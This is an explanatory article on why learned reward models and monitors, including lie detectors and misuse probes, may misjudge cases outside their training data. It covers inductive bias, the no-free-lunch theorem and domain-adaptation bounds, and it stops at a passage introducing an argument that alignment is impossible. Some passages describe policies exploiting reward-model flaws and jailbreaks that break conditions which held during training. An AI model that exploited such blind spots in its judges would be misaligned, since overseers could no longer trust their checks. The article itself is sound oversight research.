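# How reward models and monitors generalise beyond their training data

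## What are reward models and monitors, and what is an inductive bias?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use these numbers to train other AI systems, mainly chatbots. A monitor is a model that checks an AI system's behaviour while people use it and flags behaviour the developers do not want, such as lying or helping with a cyberattack. Both are learned judges, meaning trained models that score or classify another system's output. Developers train them on a finite set of labelled examples, but nearly all the cases they judge in practice are outside that set.

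### Why developers train judges instead of writing rules

A learned judge is unnecessary when success is easy to define. For example, a short program can check the answer to a sum. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes a branch of reinforcement learning that uses such checks. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of what people want from an AI system can't be checked by a simple program.

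*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A hand-written reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what the formula should be. With a rough formula, the robot often maximises the reward without cleaning the table. People can recognise a clean table when they see one, so the researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function to the answers and used it to train the system. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Honesty and tact are harder to put into a formula than a backflip, and developers of language models adopted the method.

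### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, gathered about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and asked the contractors to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt at a time. Each ranking gives between six and 36 pairs, depending on the number of responses, and each pair consists of a preferred response and a rejected one.

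The reward model starts as a base model, which is a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small new layer that outputs a single number.

Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

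P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work in much the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the difference in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice the person really made:

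loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a labeller prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. If A scored 3 points higher than B, the loss would be 0.05. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss across the pairs.

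The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, and a single score means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. The right way to evaluate the trained model is to test how well it orders new pairs. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still treats the pairwise loss as standard, though the labels may now come from a prompted language model as well as from people.

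Developers then use the finished reward model to train a second model, the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become likelier. This goes on for thousands of batches or more. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with. Leaving aside an optional extra term, their policy maximised the average of

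r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average the logarithm equals a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the usual name "KL penalty".

### How developers build a monitor

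A monitor usually answers a yes-or-no question, so its training examples are single labelled transcripts rather than pairs. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which language models had lied or told the truth, and ended each transcript with a question such as "Did you lie?". They then fine-tuned a model to predict the right answer, using about 5,000 examples per run. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on narrower data.

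A developer can also build a monitor without collecting labelled examples for it, by giving a general-purpose language model written instructions and a transcript to judge. The way this prompted monitor handles unusual cases depends on the model's earlier training and the wording of the instructions.

The type of monitor that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text itself. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded the activations at a layer in the middle of the network, and trained probes to tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The simplest design is a linear probe, which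 learns one weight for each activation. It multiplies the activations by their weights, adds up the products, averages the sums over the text, and flags the text if the result is above a chosen threshold. A probe adds very little computation because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. Google has since put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned monitors, prompted monitors and probes at spotting high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation. Kramár and colleagues combined two of these designs by having a probe classify the clear cases and send the uncertain ones, fewer than one in ten, to a language model. The pair missed fewer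 attacks than the language model did alone.

Probes vary in which activations they read and how much training data they use. The probe in *Did you lie?* (2026) reads activations at the point where the monitored model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. Training sets range from a few thousand examples to the 163,016 transcripts, from 28 families of scenarios, used to train the probe in *Telling FIBS* (2026).

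### Measuring a judge on new cases

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, which includes a particular set of users, topics and labellers, and the models that write the responses. Developers normally set aside some examples from that source and never train on them. Performance on this held-out test data shows whether the judge has learned more than the answers to the cases it trained on.

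The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labellers behind their training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as two of those labellers agreed with each other (72.6%). Ouyang and colleagues also tested the reward models on labellers whose choices they had left out of training, and accuracy fell to 69.6%. This is a mild case of out-of-distribution testing, which means testing on data from a different source or range of cases than the training examples.

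Researchers often report a monitor's AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the monitor scores a random positive case (a lie, say) above a random negative one (an honest answer). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a monitor gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

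Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC because it does not depend on the threshold, and a monitor that ranks cases well can still have a badly placed threshold. For the same reason, AUROC can overstate how well a monitor performs at a strict threshold. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

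### How a judge leaves its training data

"Out-of-distribution" covers very different situations. The simplest is a change of subject or style. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so a response in Welsh would have been out-of-distribution. Another is a change of length. The developers of the Gemini probes trained them on short prompts because long ones raised the cost of training more than tenfold, and found that existing designs performed badly on long prompts. A person could still label such cases correctly. Once developers know what data is missing, they can collect it, though this costs money.

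Training a policy against the judge also produces unfamiliar responses. The policy's outputs move towards whatever scores highly, including responses the judge overrates, so training finds the judge's errors systematically, while a change of topic exposes them only by chance. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the extreme case, called reward overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model and produces nonsense. Few such responses will be among the training pairs, because an ordinary model would rarely write them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives two purposes for the KL penalty, one of which is to keep the policy's output close to the samples the reward model was trained on. Monitors are subject to the same optimisation pressure once developers use them to train a model as well as to watch it.

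Finally, some cases are too hard for the people who label them. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, people make preference judgments under instructions and time pressure, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Lies are also hard to label. When Hopkins and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5, recheck their candidate lies with all the background information, about a quarter of the labels changed. More labels from the same people would not help, because they would contain the same mistakes. Held-out data would not expose the problem either, because a judge that reproduced the labellers' mistakes would score perfectly. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines a method in which expensive labellers check a small share of the responses, and a lie detector trained on their verdicts then helps cheaper labellers with the full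 set. A learned judge still decides which of the remaining responses deserve an expert's attention.

These situations can occur together. For example, a policy trained to get high scores might produce a persuasive but faulty proof that no labeller could have checked, in a field absent from the training data.

### Inductive bias

The training examples contain no verdict on a case like that, so the judge's verdict depends partly on its inductive bias. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

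*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) illustrates the idea with toy blocks. A learner has to predict which blocks will stay put on a table. Its two examples are a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that favours size and colour over shape may learn that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. A learner that looks only at shape will learn that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit both examples, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. The colour rule predicts that it will stay, and the shape rule predicts that it will roll. The second learner gets the sphere right only because it had a preference for shape before it saw any blocks.

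Gordon and desJardins distinguish two kinds of bias, the set of rules a learner can express and the order in which it searches through them. In a reward model or a probe, possible sources of bias include the base model, the network's design, the layer a probe reads and the training algorithm.

Inductive bias is different from social bias and statistical bias, though it can lead to either. Social bias is unfair treatment of groups of people. OpenAI tested InstructGPT for it with two sets of sentences about gender and other stereotypes, and found no significant improvement over the older GPT-3. Statistical bias is a consistent error in one direction, like that of a kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high. An inductive bias is not itself a fault, and a learner cannot do without one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*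 that any method that makes meaningful predictions must begin with an inductive bias from outside the data.

Developers used examples because they could not write down the rule they had in mind. Do those examples determine the rule, so that any judge that fits them all must also judge unlabelled cases correctly?

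## Why can training examples not settle how a judge rules on a new case?

Examples alone never determine the rule a judge applies to new cases. Ebtekar and colleagues give a short proof by counting. Suppose there are n possible cases and k possible verdicts. A rule assigns one verdict to each case, and the developers have correct labels for m of the cases. Each of the other n − m cases could receive any of the k verdicts, so k^(n−m) different rules agree with every label.

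### Counting the rules that fit

A rule that fits the training examples must match the labels on the m labelled cases, but it can give any of the k verdicts on each of the other n − m cases, so k^(n−m) rules fit. If we fix the verdict on one unlabelled case, the other n − m − 1 remain free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting rules give that verdict. This number is the same for every verdict, so each possible verdict on an unlabelled case has an equal share, 1/k, of the rules that fit.

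Suppose a monitor answers yes or no, there are only 40 possible transcripts, and developers have labelled 30 of them. Then 2^10 = 1,024 rules would fit those labels. On each of the ten unlabelled transcripts, 512 of those rules would flag it and 512 would clear it. Labelling one more transcript would cut the number of rules to 512, but they would still split 256 to 256 on each of the other nine. With 5,000 labelled transcripts and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the number of fitting rules has 302 digits.

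Reward models differ slightly because their labels are comparisons, and some comparisons follow from others. If labellers prefer A to B and B to C, every scoring rule that fits those labels must score A above C. But a rule can give any score to a response that appears in none of the training pairs and still fit them, and nearly every response that a policy writes is absent from those pairs.

Ebtekar and colleagues work through an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round after 18 as hours do on a clock. There are 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, and the learner knows that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. It has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion rules fit, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so f(0) = 0. But this cubic fits equally well:

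f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the cubic agrees with the simple rule there. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which is 9 modulo 19.

Statistical learning theory gives a reason to prefer small families of rules to large ones, but no reason to prefer one small family to another. A rule from a small family is less likely to fit by luck. There are 361 straight-line rules of the form ax + b modulo 19, and 130,321 rules if cubics are allowed. But the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b also has 361 members, including the contrived-looking cubic, so family size gives no reason to reject it in favour of a straight line. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same holds for the standard measures of how flexible a family is. For any family of yes-or-no rules, reversing every rule's verdicts on a fixed set of cases produces a new family that is exactly as flexible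 as the old one.

Held-out data does not settle how a judge rules on a new case either. Suppose a developer randomly draws rules that fit the training data until one also passes a test on held-out cases. That rule is right on the training and test cases, but its rulings on all other cases are still random guesses.

### Past problems cannot supply the bias

Developers know from training earlier judges which designs worked, but this experience alone can't justify the bias they choose. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by applying the counting result to the choice of bias itself.

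Suppose that each problem in a series of learning problems has its own correct rule, which assigns one of k verdicts to each of the same n cases. There are k^n possible rules. If the rules are numbered, the series is itself a function from a problem's position to the number of its correct rule. After the learner has seen the full answers to some of the problems, each of the k^n rules is correct for the next problem in an equal share of the possible series that fit those answers. For example, two cases and two verdicts give four possible rules. If the same rule was correct in all of the first nine problems, the series can still continue to a tenth in four ways, one for each rule.

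Evolution produced capable learners from ancestors that knew very little, but in a model by Ebtekar and colleagues, selection improves performance on new inputs only if some functions were more common than others in the original population. The model has an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day brings one input x, and a creature survives only if its output is also x. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. But if all functions were equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new input, which is no better than chance.

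### A judge with two features

For example, a very small judge might have only two inputs, whether an answer is true (1 or 0) and whether it is long (1 or 0). Its training set contains a long true answer, which the labellers called good, and a short false answer, which they called bad. Long false answers and short true answers have no labels. A rule could call each of these two kinds good or bad, so 2² = 4 rules fit the training set.

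| Rule | Long and true | Short and false | Short and true | Long and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if true | good | bad | good | bad |
| Approve if long | good | bad | bad | good |
| Approve if both | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Approve if either | good | bad | good | good |

The developers want the rule "approve if true". All four rules fit every training example, so something other than the examples must determine which one the learning algorithm selects.

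One common choice is the widest-margin linear classifier. Like a linear probe, it takes a weighted sum of the features, here with a constant added, and approves the answer if the total is above zero. Its boundary is a straight line on a graph of the two features. Many lines separate the good example from the bad one, and this classifier uses the line farthest from the nearest example. With one example on each side, that line is halfway between them, so a new answer gets the label of the closer example.

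Closeness depends on units. Suppose the developers multiply the length feature by a number s before training. The good example is now at (1, s) and the bad one is still at (0, 0). With truth and length standing for the original values of 0 or 1, the halfway line corresponds to the score

truth + s² × length − (1 + s²)/2.

The long true answer scores (1 + s²)/2 and the short false one scores −(1 + s²)/2, so the classifier gets both training examples right at every s. The two unlabelled kinds of answer score as follows:

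short and true: 1 − (1 + s²)/2 = (1 − s²)/2

long and false: s² − (1 + s²)/2 = (s² − 1)/2.

At s = 3, the short true answer scores −4 and the long false answer scores 4, so the judge rejects the true answer and approves the false one. At s = 1/3, the scores are 4/9 and −4/9, so the verdicts reverse. At s = 1, both answers score zero and lie on the boundary. The labels and the algorithm are the same in all three cases. A developer who measured length in sentences instead of paragraphs would increase s, probably without considering that this could affect whether the judge approves true answers.

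### Why gradient descent finds the widest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that ordinary training tends towards the widest margin even if nobody specifies that goal. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm for neural networks, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The theorem covers linear classifiers, a loss such as −log σ(z), and training data that some linear classifier can sort without error. Here z is the score of an example, with the sign reversed if the example is bad, so a large z means a confident correct verdict.

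Once every example is on the right side of the boundary, doubling all the weights lowers the loss further. No finite set of weights is best, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction (the ratios between them) still converges, and the verdicts depend only on that direction.

When z is large, the loss on an example is close to e^(−z), and so is the strength of its pull on the weights. An example with z = 5 pulls about 148 times as hard as one with z = 10. The examples nearest the boundary therefore do almost all the pulling, and each pull adds a multiple of that example's features to the weights. In the long run the weights are a combination of the nearest examples alone, which is the mathematical condition for the widest margin. After t steps, the weights are

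w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the widest-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows much more slowly than log t.

In the two-feature judge, the bad example has features (0, 0), so it affects the constant but not the feature weights. Every update adds a multiple of (1, s) to those weights. If they start at zero, the weight on length is always s times the weight on truth. The length feature's value is also s times that of the truth feature, so length counts s² times as much as truth, or nine times as much at s = 3.

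*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that the limit depends on neither the starting point nor the step size, so starting elsewhere only delays the result. A judge that began with nearly all its weight on truth could sort both examples correctly from the first step, yet at s = 3 it would eventually approve the long false answer. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls roughly as 1/t, while the distance from the widest-margin direction usually falls only as 1/log t. Verdicts on unfamiliar cases can therefore keep changing long after the training error has reached zero. The limit also depends on the algorithm, and adaptive methods such as Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, have a different bias.

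The theorem applies directly to some learned judges. It covers a linear probe trained by plain gradient descent, provided that some linear rule separates the training examples and the developers add no penalty on large weights. Under the same conditions, it also covers a reward model if developers train only its last layer. The features are then the differences between the base model's activations on the two responses. Developers usually train the whole network, though, and its biases are harder to work out.

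*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses wide margins to explain why linear classifiers do well on new data, because standard results connect wide margins with low error. Those results concern new data from the same source as the training data. In the example, such data would be more long true answers and more short false ones, which the judge gets right at any value of s.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

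Adding a million more long true answers and short false answers would not rule out any of the four rules in the table. A single short true answer, labelled good, would rule out two of them. It would also change the widest-margin classifier. The good examples would be at (1, s) and (1, 0), and (1, 0) would be the closest to the bad example, whatever the value of s. The boundary would then run halfway between true and false, so the judge would reject long false answers. This result depends on the preference for a wide margin as well as the new label, since "approve if either" also fits the label and would approve long false answers.

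When training examples are sampled at random from a source, a rule's chance of fitting them all depends on how often it is wrong on cases from that source. A rule that is wrong on 1% of cases has about one chance in 23,000 of fitting 1,000 examples, while a rule that is wrong on one case in a million has a 99.5% chance of fitting 5,000. If the source never produces the cases on which a rule is wrong, the rule fits every dataset from that source, however large. This is harmless as long as such cases stay rare or absent, but they may become common when users change their habits or when developers train a policy against the judge.

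### The argument from Hume to Wolpert

Philosophers knew of this problem long before machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* traces it to David Hume, who published the argument in 1739 and a shorter version in 1748. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread has done so before. This assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic can't prove the assumption, because, in Hume's words, "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Defending the assumption by its past success is circular, since past success is evidence about the future only if the assumption is true. The result about past learning problems is a related point in mathematical form. Hume concluded that habit leads people from past cases to new ones, which is close to saying that people have an inductive bias.

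Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) by asking in what respect the future resembles the past, supposing that it does. A thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before some chosen future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date.

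Goodman argued that we cannot dismiss "grue" as an artificial word with a date in its definition, because which words need a date depends on the language one starts from. Suppose "bleen" means "blue if observed before the date, and otherwise green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then need a date to define "green", as "grue if observed before the date, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a longer record of use in successful predictions.

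Ebtekar and colleagues adapt the riddle to AI safety. Suppose E is a condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the system. A response is "saferous" if it is safe when E holds or dangerous when E does not. Every response that labellers marked as safe during training was also saferous, so a system trained on those labels might have learned either concept. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, work by creating a situation where such a condition no longer holds.

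Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem (1969) shows that similarity needs a bias too, so a developer cannot avoid the riddle by having a judge treat each new case like the most similar labelled one. Suppose we measure how similar two things are by counting the classes they share, with every possible class counting equally. The four kinds of answer in the table can be grouped into 16 classes, counting the empty class and the class of all four. Any two kinds share exactly four classes, because each of the other two can be in or out. A short true answer is therefore exactly as similar to a short false answer as to a long true one. By the same reasoning, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Differences in similarity appear only when some properties count for more than others, and the number s in the example sets how much length counts.

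Mitchell brought the argument into machine learning in the 1980 paper that defined bias. Mitchell argued that a learner with no bias can do no better on new cases than a program that stores the training examples and looks them up.

The best-known mathematical version of this problem is the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their error on cases outside the training set. Loosely speaking, any two algorithms beat each other on equally many possible target rules. This is true even if one uses cross-validation, a standard method that repeatedly holds back part of the data and picks the learning algorithm that predicts that part best, and the other picks the algorithm that predicts it worst. Wolpert also showed that a large training set, a low training error and an inflexible family of rules do not together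 guarantee a low error on cases outside the training set.

The No Free Lunch theorem does not imply that all algorithms are equally good in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting of all problems as a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems that actually occur. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) goes further and calls the assumption of equal weights "unmotivated".

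### A bias toward short programs

Even if every learner needs a bias, some biases may be easier to defend than others. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for short programs, building on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from 1964. The method considers every possible program for predicting the data and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 20-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. The method predicts by a weighted vote, and programs lose weight when they predict badly.

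If loss is measured in bits, a fifty-fifty guess about a yes-or-no question has a loss of one bit. The weighted vote's total loss is never more than log₂(1/w) bits above that of a rival program with starting weight w. For a 30-bit program, the gap is at most about 30 bits, however long the sequence of predictions.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction* that, for any finite set of observations, we can rank the rules that fit them in any order of simplicity by choosing a suitable language. In a language where "long" is a basic word and "true" needs a lengthy definition, "approve if long" is a simpler rule than "approve if true". Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed amount, so enough data will outweigh the change, provided it distinguishes between the rules. But for any particular dataset,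 that fixed amount can be too large to overcome.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity in the abstract could mean almost anything. They therefore measure the length of a description relative to what a learner can already reach, including its software and stored data, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy needs only the words "text of *Hamlet*" to identify it. They prove that another method can do substantially better than theirs only if its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. No short program can create such information, so no method within the learner's reach is likely to do much better.

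This guarantee only compares the method with its rivals, and all of them may still be wrong. No computer can run the method exactly, though there is some evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate it. The guarantee also applies to a sequence in which the method learns the right answer after each prediction, while a judge in use rarely learns the right answer.

Even so, the ideal method could help to explain why a judge fails. Ebtekar and colleagues cite image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If the ideal method would avoid this mistake, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. If the ideal method would make the same mistake, the algorithm is not the problem, and developers should work out what people know about birds that the classifier was never given.

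## Does this argument show that learned oversight will fail?

The counting result proves that labelled examples alone guarantee nothing about an unlabelled case, but not that a judge will get that case wrong. In the two-feature example, a change of units alone decided whether the judge approved long false answers, so the data can't explain the failure. To predict failure, we need a further premise about the judge's inductive bias, and there are several disputes over whether anyone has supplied one.

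### Real problems are not random labellings

The no-free-lunch theorem gives every possible problem the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days, there are eight possible sequences of tasty and bad breakfasts. Any prediction method is right every day in one sequence, on two days in three sequences, on one day in another three, and never in the last, so every method is right half the time on average. This average treats all sequences as equally likely, which means that even after 100 tasty breakfasts the chance of another is exactly one half. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so it is unsurprising that no method does better than another.

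Wolpert argued in 1996 that users of an algorithm must show that the real weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weights need justification just as much. They prefer the weaker claim that, for any method that uses only data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another method does well. This claim does not depend on any choice of weights.

There is also direct evidence that real problems are unlike random ones. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured how far they could compress the labels in real datasets. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces some data, and random data almost never have a program much shorter than themselves. A classifier can compress labels because a label it confidently predicts takes little space to record. Suppose a classifier gives the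 correct answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 10,000 yes-or-no cases. Each label then takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so all 10,000 take about 1,520 bits instead of 10,000. If the classifier itself takes 5,000 bits to store, the total is 6,520, a saving of 3,480 bits. The chance of saving k bits or more on random labels is at most 2^(1−k), which is practically zero for k = 3,480.

Goldblum and colleagues did this for two standard sets of images and for tables on various subjects, and could compress most of them by a wide margin. They also arranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays as pictures and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still learned rules that provably carried over to new rows of the same tables. A single bias toward simple rules can therefore work across subjects that have little in common.

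This answers the claim that all learners are equally good, but it does little to reassure the developer of a judge. The rule "approve if long" is about as short as "approve if true", and labels that followed either one would compress equally well. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and test cases that fall outside its training distribution, and their argument is about the first.

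### Algorithms that come with stated assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's second criticism is that the no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that turns data into a rule, but many standard algorithms also take a set of candidate rules that the user chooses. The user assumes that this set contains a good rule, so it makes sense to ask whether an algorithm uses that assumption well.

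The most common method picks the candidate with the fewest training errors. With enough data, its choice is nearly as good as the best candidate, while picking the candidate with the most errors gives one close to the worst. A similar argument counts against Wolpert's claim that cross-validation is no better than its reverse. If a developer uses half of n examples to train m algorithms and the other half to choose between them, the expected error of the chosen one is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best. With 100 algorithms and 10,000 examples, that is about two percentage points.

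All these results are relative to a set of candidate rules, which learning theory calls a model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes this as justifying the method given a model, without justifying any model absolutely. Any reason to expect the set to contain a good rule rests on earlier assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads back to Hume's problem of induction. They also note that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning. The developers of a reward model never write down their candidate rules, so it is unclear which assumption they would have to defend.

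### What learning theory guarantees

To derive the guarantee for a finite set of rules, suppose developers fix a finite set H of candidate rules before they see any data, and then collect m labelled examples at random from one source. A rule's true error is the share of cases from that source that it gets wrong.

For a single rule, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the sample can be. The chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). But the learner chooses its rule after looking at the data, and it might choose one that merely got lucky. The chance that at least one of the |H| rules got that lucky is at most |H| × e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every rule in the set at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

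true error ≤ training error + √( (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 2^100 candidate rules and a required confidence of 99%, so δ = 0.01. Then ln |H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.0037, and its square root is 0.061. A judge that got 3% of its training examples wrong would therefore get at most about 9% of new cases from the same source wrong. If it made no training errors, a sharper version of the calculation gives an error rate below 0.75% on new cases from that source.

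The set in this example has more than 10^30 rules, yet 10,000 examples are enough because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. This is consistent with the counting result, which covers every possible rule and shows that those fitting the training data split evenly on each new case, because a set of 2^100 rules is tiny compared with the 2^10,000 ways of labelling 10,000 cases. If the labels were random, the chance that at least one rule in the set fit them all would be at most 2^100 / 2^10,000, or 2^(−9,900), so a learner restricted to the set would almost certainly fail to fit them. Finding a rule that fits is therefore strong evidence that the labels follow a pattern and that the rule has captured it for that source.

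Goldblum and colleagues use a more general version in which each rule has its own starting weight. If the weight halves with each extra bit of a rule's description, the allowance in the example is 3 percentage points for a 20-bit rule and 59 for a 10,000-bit rule. The bound holds even if the correct rule is long, but a bias toward short rules helps only when some short rule fits the data.

The first step fails when the source of cases changes. Hoeffding's inequality relates the average over a sample to the average over the source it was drawn from. If a judge's cases now come from a different source, its training error still estimates its error on the old source, and a larger sample from the old source only makes that estimate more precise. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that most statistical learning guarantees assume the environment doesn't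 change. "Approve if long" can therefore satisfy the bound on its training source and still be wrong about every unlabelled answer in the two-feature example.

### Guarantees for a new source of cases

Domain adaptation is the study of learners that train on one source of cases and work on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, examined the situation where labelled data are plentiful for the first source and scarce or absent for the second. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides that draws on this work, gives a bound for a learner with no data at all from the new source. In words, it is

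error on the new source ≤ best achievable error there + sampling term + 2 × change in labels + 2 × change in inputs.

The best achievable error is the error of the best candidate rule. The sampling term shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The change in labels is how much the correct answers for the same inputs differ, on average, between the old source and the new one. The change in inputs is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any one group of inputs. It is 0 if the sources produce the same inputs equally often and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

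Suppose half of a monitor's training conversations were about programming, the share rises to 60% in use, and nothing else changes. The distance is 0.1, so the bound allows for up to 20 percentage points of extra error. At a distance of 0.5, the last term alone reaches 100%, the highest possible error rate, so the bound gives no information. The distance between the labelled and unlabelled answers in the two-feature example is 1. It may also be close to 1 when a policy has learned to write responses that people and ordinary models almost never write.

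An uninformative bound gives no assurance that the judge will work, but it isn't evidence that the judge will fail. The distance is also 1 when a monitor trained only on English conversations is used on French ones, and that monitor may work well if its base model processes the two languages similarly.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that an algorithm with only unlabelled cases from the new source cannot guarantee success there without assuming both that the two sources produce similar inputs and that some single rule in the set does well on both. If either assumption is missing, there is no guarantee, even if the correct label for each input never changes. The two-feature judge shows why the inputs need to be similar. The correct labels stay the same and "approve if true" is perfect on both sources, but an algorithm cannot tell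 from unlabelled short answers that truth is what counts.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* adds that even when the labelling rule stays the same, guarantees require either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples. Such prior knowledge is an inductive bias that there is reason to trust.

### Arvan's impossibility argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same logical facts. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he calls AI alignment "a fool's errand" and summarises a proof published in *AI & Society*. His argument is about language models in general, so it would also apply to reward models and the many monitors that developers build from language models.

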